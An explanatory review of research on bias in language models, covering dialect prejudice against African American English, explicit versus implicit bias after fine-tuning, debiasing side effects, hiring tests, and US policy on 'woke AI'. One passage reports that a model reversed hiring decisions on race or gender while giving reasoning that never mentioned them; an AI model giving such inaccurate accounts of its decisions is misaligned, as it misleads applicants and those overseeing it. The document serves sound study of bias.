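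Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two ways RLHF could have contributed to these differences. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs, and training may discourage a model from answering people it might mislead. But they tested only finished models, so they couldn't check either idea.

### Why the results differ

Results differ partly because the models differ. OpenAI's models did well both in the company's own study and in the independent test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, where GPT-4 almost never refused. Gemma often asked for more context when the user gave a bio, while Qwen never did. Large gaps between groups are evidently avoidable, and a result for one developer's chatbot may not apply to another's.

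The signals also differed in strength. A first name is a weak clue to someone's background, and a model has little reason to use it when answering most questions. A bio that mentions a lack of schooling gives the model a reason to change its answer, sometimes a good one, since a reader with little education may want a simpler explanation. That reason can't justify a wrong answer or a refusal, but it makes some difference in treatment more likely.

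The size of the gap also depends on the type of request. Haq and Saldías chose sensitive subjects, but most ordinary messages have nothing to do with race or religion. Suppose a model refuses minority users 10 percentage points more often on sensitive subjects, treats everyone the same otherwise, and gets 1 message in 50 on such a subject. The gap across all messages is then only 0.2 points. A study that averages over random chats could easily miss it, even though the 10-point gap would matter to a user who wanted to discuss discrimination.

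OpenAI's method also doesn't measure any effect of dialect, because it changes only the user's name. At the time of the study, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats, whereas every chat contains the user's writing. The sentiment test suggests that dialect can change how a model interprets a message even if names make almost no difference.

The studies that compared models before and after fine-tuning examined different stages of training. Ryan and colleagues found that the gap between varieties of English grew mostly when developers trained models on good answers. Eloundou and colleagues started with models that had already been through that stage and found that reinforcement learning greatly reduced stereotyping based on names. Both results could hold for the same chatbot. Training on example answers may improve a model most in the variety of English the examples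 use, and reinforcement learning can then make the model less sensitive to a user's name without closing that gap.

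## Does fine-tuning remove bias or only make it harder to see?

Corrective fine-tuning clearly changes how models answer open questions about a group, and bias in those answers is called explicit bias. Implicit bias shows only in indirect tasks, such as pairing words or judging the writer of a text. If fine-tuning reduces only explicit bias, it helps Black people when a prompt mentions their race, but not when a model infers their race from how they write. White users who write in mainstream English rarely face this implicit bias, so fine-tuning could serve the two groups unequally even if models answered every open question fairly.

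### What a dialect brings out

Sociolinguists study prejudice against dialects with the "matched guise" technique, in which they play people recordings in two dialects and ask what the speakers are like. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this technique to language models. It used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), each with a translation into mainstream English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and its translation begins "I am so happy", and neither version mentions race.

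The researchers put each version into prompts such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The association between an adjective *x* and AAE is the average, over all pairs of tweets, of

log [P(*x* after the AAE version) / P(*x* after the mainstream version)].

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.02 after the AAE version and 0.01 after the other, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A score of 0 means the dialect makes no difference.

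The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose the traits they thought typical of ethnic groups. In all five model families tested, the adjectives most associated with AAE were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in those studies. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that the models were not simply reacting to non-standard writing.

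Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it. The table combines their results with the word lists in their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). Favourability runs from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top words for African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
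| Average favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Top words for writers of AAE | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Average favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

(The journal article omits the minus sign from −0.22, but the preprint includes it, and only the negative figure fits the article's statistical test.)

Explicit stereotyping fell greatly, while the strength of implicit stereotypes rose only from 0.153 to 0.187, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only nine prompts per model, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly a fifth to a rise of about three-fifths in implicit stereotyping. The gap between explicit and implicit bias therefore widened because explicit bias fell. The comparison doesn't show that human feedback made implicit bias worse, and the two models may also differ in other ways.

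Hofmann and colleagues suggest this happens because common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and mainstream English equally. Reward models that score AAE less accurately are unlikely to correct this.

The models also judged imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text the defendant had written. They chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in mainstream English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for mainstream English. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback, followed the same pattern. Real courts would not decide a murder case from one short text, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size in practice.

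### Measuring before and after

Researchers can study fine-tuning more cleanly by doing the training themselves. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama 3 8B in three ways: with DPO, with a DPO variant that needs no reference model, and with reinforcement learning from a reward model. They also trained Mistral 7B with DPO. They plotted each adjective's association with AAE against its favourability. An unbiased model would produce a flat line at zero.

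The explicit associations changed more than the implicit ones. None of the methods changed the implicit associations much, and neither did training for longer or on two other preference datasets. This suggests that implicit bias forms mainly in pre-training. Llama 3 associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAE, and neutral traits with mainstream English, so its bias was not simple hostility. Mistral began with a different pattern. The results for jobs were more consistent. Nearly every model associated AAE with less prestigious occupations when the AAE and mainstream texts differed in content.

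The researchers also had GPT-3.5 translate 74,806 examples from the Helpful and Harmless dataset into African American English (AAE), and the overall pattern held when they trained on those. Another experiment suggested that training on good answers first makes a model harder to change later. DPO shifted the average association by 0.175 without that stage and by 0.053 with it.

These were fairly weak treatments. The team had the resources to adjust only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), and the main dataset was Helpful and Harmless, in which many of the preferred replies are poor examples. Even the explicit associations with African Americans remained unfavourable on average, so the results are little evidence about whether a better method could fix implicit bias.

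Meta's own fine-tuned version of Llama 3, which had far more training, came closest to a flat line when the paired texts had the same meaning. Nearly all its associations were below zero, so most adjectives, good and bad, were less likely after the AAE text than after its pair. Barnhart and colleagues interpret this as a new bias replacing the old one. It could also mean that the model had become less likely to describe writers of AAE with any of these adjectives, which would be a smaller problem than calling them lazy.

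### Two texts side by side

Asking a language model to compare people, as employers and teachers may do, can bring out more bias than asking about each person separately. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models saw the two versions of each tweet either separately or together.

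The mainstream version generally got better ratings even when the models rated each version separately. For articulation, the gap measured by Cohen's *d* (here, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences) was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models, a medium effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rated both versions together, its *d* values rose by 52% on average. The gaps also widened for most traits in the other two models, but several other versions of Llama showed smaller effects in comparisons than Llama-3.1-8B, so the amplification is not universal.

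The design may exaggerate how much dialect matters in real comparisons. The two tweets have the same meaning, so a model can distinguish them only by dialect. Two job applicants would also differ in experience and in what they wrote, which could make their dialects matter less. But ranking applicants for a recruiter still requires the model to distinguish between them, which is a reason to test comparisons as well as single ratings.

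Labelling the tweets as AAE or mainstream English made the gaps even larger in comparisons for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Mentioning race, by contrast, seems to make a fine-tuned model more careful about possible bias. Perhaps developers have trained their models to be careful about the word "Black" but not about the name of a dialect.

Kondapally and colleagues then tried to correct the bias in Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the mainstream one. The results were mixed when the model rated tweets separately, and the paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. When it compared tweets, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The training examples contained only separate ratings, so the model may have learned to give certain scores without learning to ignore dialect.

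### When "black" could be a colour

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how fine-tuning might hide a bias. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with Meta's fine-tuned version, using 9,232 prompts. The implicit prompts asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". The explicit prompts asked how much it agreed that black is related to revolver and white to wallet. Other prompts used words about guilt and innocence, or pleasant and unpleasant things.

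| Biased answers | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

On these figures, fine-tuning nearly eliminated explicit bias and made implicit bias much worse. But base models often follow instructions poorly, and random answers would pull the implicit bias score towards 50%. If two-thirds of the base model's answers were random and the rest were as biased as the fine-tuned model's, the base model would score about 64%. Some of the apparent increase in implicit bias could therefore come from the fine-tuned model doing the task more reliably.

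Sun and colleagues propose a different explanation. "Black" can be a race or a colour. They think the fine-tuned model treats it as a colour when the context is unclear, so nothing triggers the safeguards it learned for race. When they added a prefix stating that the words were colours, the implicit score was 93.6%, almost the same as without the prefix.

To look inside the model, they used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B:

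1. They ran a pairing prompt and saved the model's activations for "black" and "white".
2. They gave the model a second prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour.
3. They replaced the activations for the masked word with the saved ones, one layer at a time, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

The "race-blind score" is the average change for "colour" minus the average change for "race". A positive score means the saved activations pushed the answer towards colour. The fine-tuned model scored 0.188 with ordinary pairing prompts and 0.189 with prompts openly about colour. It scored −0.345 when the prompts used names associated with Black or white people, such as DeShawn and Jake, so the model could represent race when the context made it clear. The base model's scores were all close to zero.

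This is only a correlation between what the model represents and how it answers, so the researchers also intervened. They saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the fine-tuned 8B model did the pairing task. Its implicit score fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and its score for weapons fell from 90% to 57.5%. Inserting the activations in early layers worked best, and inserting them after layer 18 did little. This difference between layers makes it less likely that any disturbance to the model would have had the same effect.

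Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers wrote 431 examples in which "black" and "white" were ambiguous in the question but clearly meant race in the answer. Training on these lowered the implicit score to 42.4%, and training only the early layers worked just as well. Explicit bias fell too, from 61.1% to 11.5% with the early layers and to 0.5% with all layers. But the model trained on all layers failed to give a definite answer 16.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the early-layer version and 0.7% before fine-tuning. These results suggest that making a model more aware of race can work better than the usual approach of making it forget a bias.

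The 61.1% is also a problem for the explanation. The 70B model seemed nearly unbiased when asked openly, but the fine-tuned 8B model did not. The evidence about the mechanism comes from the 8B model, where fine-tuning had not hidden the bias very well.

When names replaced "black" and "white", the fine-tuned 70B model's implicit score was 38.5%, below the neutral 50%. This doesn't necessarily mean the model was biased against white people, because the scoring counts any answer without the anti-Black pairing as unbiased, including a refusal. But the result further limits the conclusion, because the very high scores appeared when the words could refer to colours and not when the prompt was clearly about people.

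Sun and colleagues count an association, such as pairing the colour black with guilt, as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever its cause. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but it is less useful for predicting how a model will treat a Black job applicant, whose application would probably contain a name, an address or a dialect rather than the bare word "black".

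Another study of the Llama family, *Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found no such increase after fine-tuning. The researchers asked models to fill the blanks in sentences with names or other words associated with different groups, then asked whether they agreed with the same stereotypes stated openly. Fine-tuning greatly reduced explicit bias, while implicit bias stayed within a fixed range regardless of how long training lasted. With larger models and more training data, explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose. Both studies found that explicit bias is much easier to reduce, but they disagree on whether fine-tuning makes implicit bias worse.

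### Seven models from 2026

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven models newer than Llama 3, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Grok 4.1. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security and so has an interest in finding weaknesses. They used about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias. The prompts covered seven tasks, ranging from open questions about who should get a job or a resource to filling in blanks. Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model chose the stereotype, with 0.5 as neutral.

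The paper's summary is that models go against stereotypes in explicit tasks and reproduce them in implicit ones. Its results mostly show something else:

| Task | Type | Refused | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision between two people, all models | Explicit | 16.1% | 0.980 |
| Sentence completion, all models | Implicit | 9.7% | 0.815 |
| Decision between two people, GPT-5.4-mini | Explicit | 22.9% | 1.00 |
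| Sentence completion, GPT-5.4-mini | Implicit | 1.6% | 0.574 |

When models answered the explicit decision prompts, they almost always chose the stereotype. Even if we count refusals as unbiased, the models gave stereotyped answers to more of the decision prompts (about 82%) than the sentence prompts (about 74%). GPT-5.4-mini gave them to about 77% of the decision prompts and 56% of the sentence prompts, so it was clearly more biased on the explicit task.

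The summary fits only one explicit task, in which models judged which of two scenarios was more plausible. Their average score was 0.537, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156, well on the anti-stereotype side. The safest conclusion is that a model's score depends heavily on the task, and that a developer who reports results from only one task may give a very misleading impression.

The study also can't show that fine-tuning caused these differences, because it didn't test any model before and after fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues treat the Grok models as less safety-trained and point out that these models stereotyped heavily in every task, but Grok differs from the other models in much more than safety training.

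A more convincing finding is that the models refused negative descriptions more often than positive ones. In the fill-in-the-blank task, they refused 8.7% of caste prompts with words such as "polluted" but only 1.0% of those with words such as "pure". For race, the rates were 13.6% and 3.4%. When the models did answer, they nearly always followed the stereotype. A model that won't call Dalits impure but will call Brahmins pure still expresses much of the caste hierarchy. The safeguard was weak even against insults, as the models refused fewer than one in seven negative prompts for every kind of bias.

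Kumar and colleagues also argue that stereotyping is strongest where researchers have built the fewest benchmarks.

| Kind of bias | Published benchmarks | Average stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| Political party or ideology | 2 | 0.838 |
| Social class | 2 | 0.758 |
| Caste | 1 | 0.727 |
| Health | 2 | 0.724 |
| Accent | 1 | 0.711 |
| Gender | 8 | 0.654 |
| Country | 1 | 0.650 |
| Race | 7 | 0.606 |
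| Religion | 4 | 0.581 |

Categories with more benchmarks tend to have lower scores, but the tendency is not strong. Gender has the most benchmarks, yet it scores slightly worse than country, which has one. The correlation between the number of benchmarks and the score is about −0.54, which could easily arise by chance with only nine rows. The researchers acknowledge other possible causes, such as training data that is mostly Western. Still, the high score for caste fits the other evidence that developers have done less about caste bias.

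### Do indirect tests predict harm?

Psychologists designed the original implicit association test for people. It measures how much faster someone sorts words when the pairings match a stereotype, so it can detect associations the person would deny. The versions for language models record only which pairing the model chooses. A model could treat the task as a question about which associations are common and answer correctly, even if it never acts on the stereotype. A model that knew nothing about stereotypes would also be bad at recognising them.

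*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, accepts part of this objection. It describes implicit bias as a concern mainly if it affects a system's decisions.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning makes bias harder to see without removing it. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models association tests and medical decision tasks. All ten showed implicit bias, which was strongest for race and socioeconomic status, and stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices. Such a link can be statistically significant and still weak, but it is the kind of evidence needed to show that the remaining bias affects decisions.

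The dialect studies partly avoid this problem because people really do write in AAE, whereas few users ask a chatbot to pair "black" with "revolver". Hofmann and colleagues found effects on job matching and verdicts as well as on adjectives. Vedula and colleagues' results for questions that only hinted at a person's caste support the same conclusion.

Some evidence points the other way. The score on Sun and colleagues' indirect test fell from 91.4% to 38.5% when names replaced the two ambiguous words, so a high score may not carry over even to a very similar test. Eloundou and colleagues found very few harmful stereotypes when they changed users' names in real ChatGPT conversations. Kondapally and colleagues caution that their ratings don't translate directly into real decisions, where a person may check the model's output.

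Measured bias can also depend on whether a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many current models can. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that turning this on reduced implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings, though the effect varied with the model and the kind of bias. If this holds, older tests may overstate the bias that users of reasoning models encounter.

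But Jia and colleagues found that reasoning made no significant difference, and in Kumar and colleagues' tests Grok's average stereotype score was above 0.82 with or without it. A reduction in bias that depends on a setting also protects people unevenly. An employer who turns reasoning off to screen thousands of applications more cheaply could bring the bias back, and the applicants would have no way of knowing.

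## Does correcting bias against one group disadvantage others, including majorities?

A language model stores what it has learned about every group in the same weights, so changing how it treats one group can alter how it treats another. The effect can be good. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, training on harms specific to one culture also reduced harms that people recognise everywhere. But some corrections have helped one group and disadvantaged another, and in some hiring tests, fine-tuned models have favoured women and Black candidates over men and white candidates.

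### Side effects on other kinds of bias

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried to reduce one kind of bias at a time (gender, race, religion or profession) and then measured all four kinds. They tested four methods on ten models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Two methods removed a "bias direction" from the model's activations as it ran, one at a single layer and the other at the last five. A third, BiasEdit, changed a small part of the model's weights. The fourth put an instruction to avoid stereotypes before the text.

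The test items came from StereoSet, a benchmark that gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible next sentences. One fits a stereotype (he doesn't speak English), one contradicts it (he went to college and is a teacher), and one is irrelevant (dogs have funny tails). Coherence, *C*, is the percentage of items for which the model finds at least one of the first two sentences more probable than the irrelevant one. The stereotype score, *S*, is the percentage for which it finds the stereotype more probable than its opposite, so 50 means no preference. The benchmark combines them as

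score = *C* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*)/50,

which has a maximum of 100.

The corrections significantly improved the score for the bias they targeted in only 20.6% of the 160 cases. They significantly worsened the score for another kind of bias in 31.5% of the 480 possible cases, or about 150. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce at most about 24 such cases.

A model's score can get worse because the model becomes less coherent, so these figures don't show that bias moved from one group to another 150 times. Suppose a model starts with *C* = 90 and *S* = 60, for a score of 72. If a correction lowers *S* to 55 but also *C* to 78, the score falls to 70.2, although the model is less biased.

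The averages suggest that this kind of general damage was common. Corrections aimed at profession lowered the profession score by 3.16 points, and corrections aimed at race lowered it by 3.20. The two figures would probably differ more if the main problem were prejudice spilling over from race to profession. Coherence also fell in seven of the ten models. But when Chand and colleagues plotted the stereotype scores separately, they found many cases where stereotyping fell for the target and rose elsewhere, so some of the spillover was real.

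Religion had both the largest beneficial and the largest harmful side effects. The researchers suggest that models learn about religion together with gender roles, ethnicity and jobs, so changing one changes the others. But StereoSet has only 78 usable items on religion, compared with 976 on race, so the religion scores are also much noisier.

The four methods all differ from the corrective fine-tuning that developers usually do. Seven of the ten models also had no instruction tuning, which may be one reason why telling them to avoid stereotypes often failed. The shared-representations explanation would also apply to fine-tuning, which changes weights that the model uses for many subjects. But fine-tuning can include examples about many groups at once, and preference training penalises the model for changing too much from its starting point. Deleting a direction from the activations has neither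 protection, so we need tests of fine-tuning itself.

### Five groups gain and a sixth loses

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) provide one such test in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, although they aimed to represent groups' opinions accurately, not to prevent offensive text. They had models answer the World Values Survey question "How important is God in your life?" on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model answered 100 times as each of 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education.

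The researchers then compared each persona's answers with those of real people in the same group. They measured the error with the same distance between distributions that Occhipinti and colleagues used, divided here by 9, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

The researchers fine-tuned each of two models on the five personas it had served worst. These were all American for Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model, and all Chinese for Qwen3-4B, a model from China. The training examples used the personas' most common answers to about 200 other survey questions, none of them about religion, so the models could not memorise the right answers to the test question.

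Bielik's error fell by 14% to 21% for all five target personas. Qwen's error rose by 14% to 24% for four of its five personas and barely changed for the fifth.

The average change for the 58 personas that were not targets was small and statistically insignificant in both models. A developer who stopped there might conclude that the training was safe. Breaking the results down by country gives a different picture (positive numbers mean a larger error):

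| Non-target personas | Bielik, trained on American personas | Qwen, trained on Chinese personas |
|---|---|---|
| China | +0.077 (20 of 23 worse) | +0.085 (16 of 18 worse) |
| Slovakia | −0.032 (3 of 23 worse) | −0.001 (10 of 23 worse) |
| United States | +0.008 (6 of 12 worse) | −0.047 (1 of 17 worse) |
| All 58 | +0.019 | +0.012 |

Bielik's average is (23 × 0.077 − 23 × 0.032 + 12 × 0.008)/58, or about 0.019. The improvement for Slovak personas offsets much of the harm to Chinese personas, and including American personas lowers the average further.

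The worst result was for Chinese men aged 65 or over with little education, whose error rose by 251%, from about 0.13 to 0.44. That is higher than the largest error among the five American targets before training, which was 0.37. After training, Bielik's five worst-served personas were all Chinese, and four were aged 65 or over.

The significance test also made the harm easier to miss, because Czolgowski and Iyasele used a stricter threshold to correct for running four tests. Without the correction, Bielik's average increase in error has a *p*-value of about 0.08. Such corrections are standard practice when the worry is a false discovery, but overlooking a real harm may be the more serious mistake when a developer is checking whether a change is safe.

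The researchers think Bielik learned to answer more like religious Americans for every persona. They think this helped Slovaks, who are about as religious on average, and hurt the much more secular Chinese personas. But Qwen was trained on Chinese answers, and its errors also tended to fall for Americans and rise for Chinese personas. Its answers for the worst-served Chinese persona moved further up the scale, away from the truth. Perhaps both models mostly learned to choose higher numbers. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen personas could have tested this.

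The study also used one survey question and one prompt wording, so the size of the effects may not carry over to other subjects.

### Hiring tests that favour women and Black candidates

A correction, or whatever else makes a model favour a minority, can also disadvantage majorities. An early sign came from automated red-teaming by Perez and colleagues, in which a chatbot often wrote offensively about white men. Hiring tests provide stronger evidence because they compare decisions about people with the same qualifications.

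In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide whether to interview candidates based on real résumés of information technology workers, changing only details that indicated race or gender, such as the name. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open-weight models, none of which is among today's leading models.

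Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. When the rest of the prompt was simple, the instruction kept interview rates for Black and white candidates nearly equal. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. For example, adding details about Meta increased Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates from 2 to 11 points.

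The gap was about as large when the researchers deleted Meta's statements about diversity, so those statements don't appear to have caused it. Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before answering removed the racial gap in one setting, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The models' explanations did not help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, but neither appeared in its reasoning in any of those cases. A rejected applicant who asked why would have received a plausible explanation based on their qualifications.

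Such a gap does more harm to each person it disadvantages when their group is small. Suppose one applicant in ten is Black, the rest are white, and the company has a fixed number of interviews to offer. Compared with equal treatment, an 11-point gap in favour of Black applicants raises each one's chance of an interview by 9.9 points and lowers each white applicant's chance by 1.1 points. The same gap in favour of white applicants would lower each Black applicant's chance by 9.9 points. The smaller harm to each white applicant doesn't excuse the first gap, since American law generally forbids employers to choose by race, whichever race benefits.

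Karvonen and Marks tested no base models, so they don't show that fine-tuning caused the preference. Fine-tuning on many examples of discrimination against women and minorities could plausibly teach a model to favor those groups when a prompt mentions discrimination. But the preference could also come from pre-training or from the anti-bias instructions. The size of the gap varied with the wording of those instructions.

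### Why other tests find the opposite

In dialect tests, which differ from the résumé tests in several ways, Hofmann's and Barnhart's teams found the opposite bias. Models tended to associate African American English (AAE) with less prestigious jobs.

A résumé lists the candidate's achievements, whereas a tweet contains little direct evidence of the writer's ability, so a stereotype can influence the model's assessment. Unlike the dialect prompts, the résumé prompts also included a warning against discrimination and described a situation in which discrimination is a well-known danger.

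The type of clue probably matters too. Fine-tuning may counter bias more strongly for names than for dialect, as the below-neutral score for names in Sun and colleagues' pairing test suggests. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models also favoured Black candidates when the clue was less direct than a name. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Perhaps models treat a college as a credential and non-standard grammar as a fault.

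The size of the gap also depends on how much detail the test includes. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study by An and colleagues, which used job descriptions and found race and gender gaps of only 1 to 2%. Karvonen and Marks's own prompts usually had no detailed job description, so the model had less information beyond the résumé. They also cite JobFair, a benchmark whose results showed a bias against men.

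These results are compatible, because the same model could favour a Black applicant whose résumé lists a degree and penalise another whose cover letter is in AAE. Averaging the two would make the model look fair to Black applicants even though it treated both unfairly.

### Removing race from the decision

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. They found the direction, *u*, in each layer's activations that best separated prompts about Black people from prompts about white people, and the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups along that direction. While the model was running, they replaced its activations, *v*, with

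*v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

Here *v* · *u* is the position of the activations along the direction. If *b* is 2, the formula moves a candidate's activations back by 3 if they are at 5 and forward by 3 if they are at −1. Both end up at 2, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the candidates apart. The researchers did the same for gender.

This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. It also worked for the college clues, even though the directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, which suggests the models had been inferring race from the colleges. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

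This method corrects a bias in either direction, unlike training a model to treat one group more favorably. But it assumes that the right decision never depends on the group, which is reasonable for interviews but not for many other questions.

### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, so a shop that forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap but not a hijab. A model that treats the two alike misapplies the law and disadvantages Muslim applicants.

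Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness sometimes requires a model to distinguish between groups. They cite evidence that medical models can be worse at correcting for racial disparities when they ignore race. Their example from history is the pictures of racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini produced. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating all groups the same.

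They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, the right answer to half the questions is one of two groups, and the right answer to the other half is that there is no relevant difference. If *A* is the number of questions in the first half for which the model picks the correct group, and *W* is the number in the second half for which it wrongly picks a group, then

difference awareness = *A*/1,000

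contextual awareness = *A*/(*A* + *W*).

A model with *A* = 600 and *W* = 200 scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. If a correction makes it more reluctant to distinguish between groups, so that *A* = 300 and *W* = 50, its difference awareness falls to 0.3 while its contextual awareness rises to 0.86. Both scores are needed because a model that always picks a group, and picks correctly whenever there is a correct one, scores 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

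Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on tests of difference awareness and contextual awareness. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues then added four debiasing prompts from earlier research to three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. One of the prompts told the model that it was illegal to take any protected characteristic into account, which makes the result less surprising. Still, it shows that instructions to ignore groups can cause factual errors. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning also affects difference awareness, but they didn't compare models before and after it.

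### Can models tell when to distinguish?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, first decide whether a question called for equal or different treatment and then answer it. In 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, this two-step method gave higher difference awareness than any of four other prompting methods.

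But many of the models were bad at the first step, deciding whether different treatment was warranted. Llama-3-8B classified at least 98.9% of the questions in every set as warranting it, when the correct figure was 50%. A model that nearly always distinguishes between groups will tend to score highly on difference awareness, so the improvement is weak evidence of better judgement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models still relied on a shortcut, but now in the first step. Researchers have also tried to teach models when different treatment is warranted, using a fine-tuning method called DART.

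Half of the questions have a deeper problem because they ask about values rather than facts. One asks whether there should be a greater effort to increase the representation of Black Americans, white Americans, or neither among management analysts. The benchmark counts "Black Americans" as correct because they are under-represented in that well-paid job. Someone who opposes affirmative action would choose "neither" and might see the benchmark's answer as biased against white people.

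Wang and colleagues state the value behind each set, advise against averaging scores across the sets, and say that people with other values may prefer other questions. A low score on a factual set means that the model got facts wrong, but a low score on a value-based set may only mean that its answers conflict with the benchmark's values.

### The dispute over "woke AI"

The same disagreement is now part of American government policy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The White House budget office's memo on carrying it out, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), describes the order's aim as ensuring that the language models the government buys are reliable and free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas".

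The order sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Models must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", according to GovExec (2025). David Sacks, Trump's "AI czar", said the order mainly targeted diversity, equity and inclusion. But Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the memo reads more like rules for high-risk contracts and uses the word "woke" only when naming the order.

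The policy is in force. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise (Digital Policy Alert, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence*). The Department of Energy sent its contracting officers a letter about the memo in May (DOE, *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05*, 2026). The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued an AI contract clause around the start of October (Will, *'Hallelujah'*, 2026). Later that month, the Pentagon issued guidance to support the two principles (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

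Supporters of the order have some evidence. A Washington Post analysis found that GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time, both sides 47% of the time, and never a purely right-leaning view. These figures come second-hand from a Taiwanese news summary, 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). But they measure political opinions, which are a poor guide to how a model treats people. For example, a chatbot could argue for affirmative action and still rate an AAE speaker as less intelligent.

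The hiring results are more direct evidence that majorities can be disadvantaged. The order's supporters and Wang and colleagues should also agree that the diverse Nazis were a mistake, since both want models to get history right. In the case of the management analysts, they are likely to disagree about whether the model is correcting for past discrimination or following ideological dogma, and testing cannot settle that.

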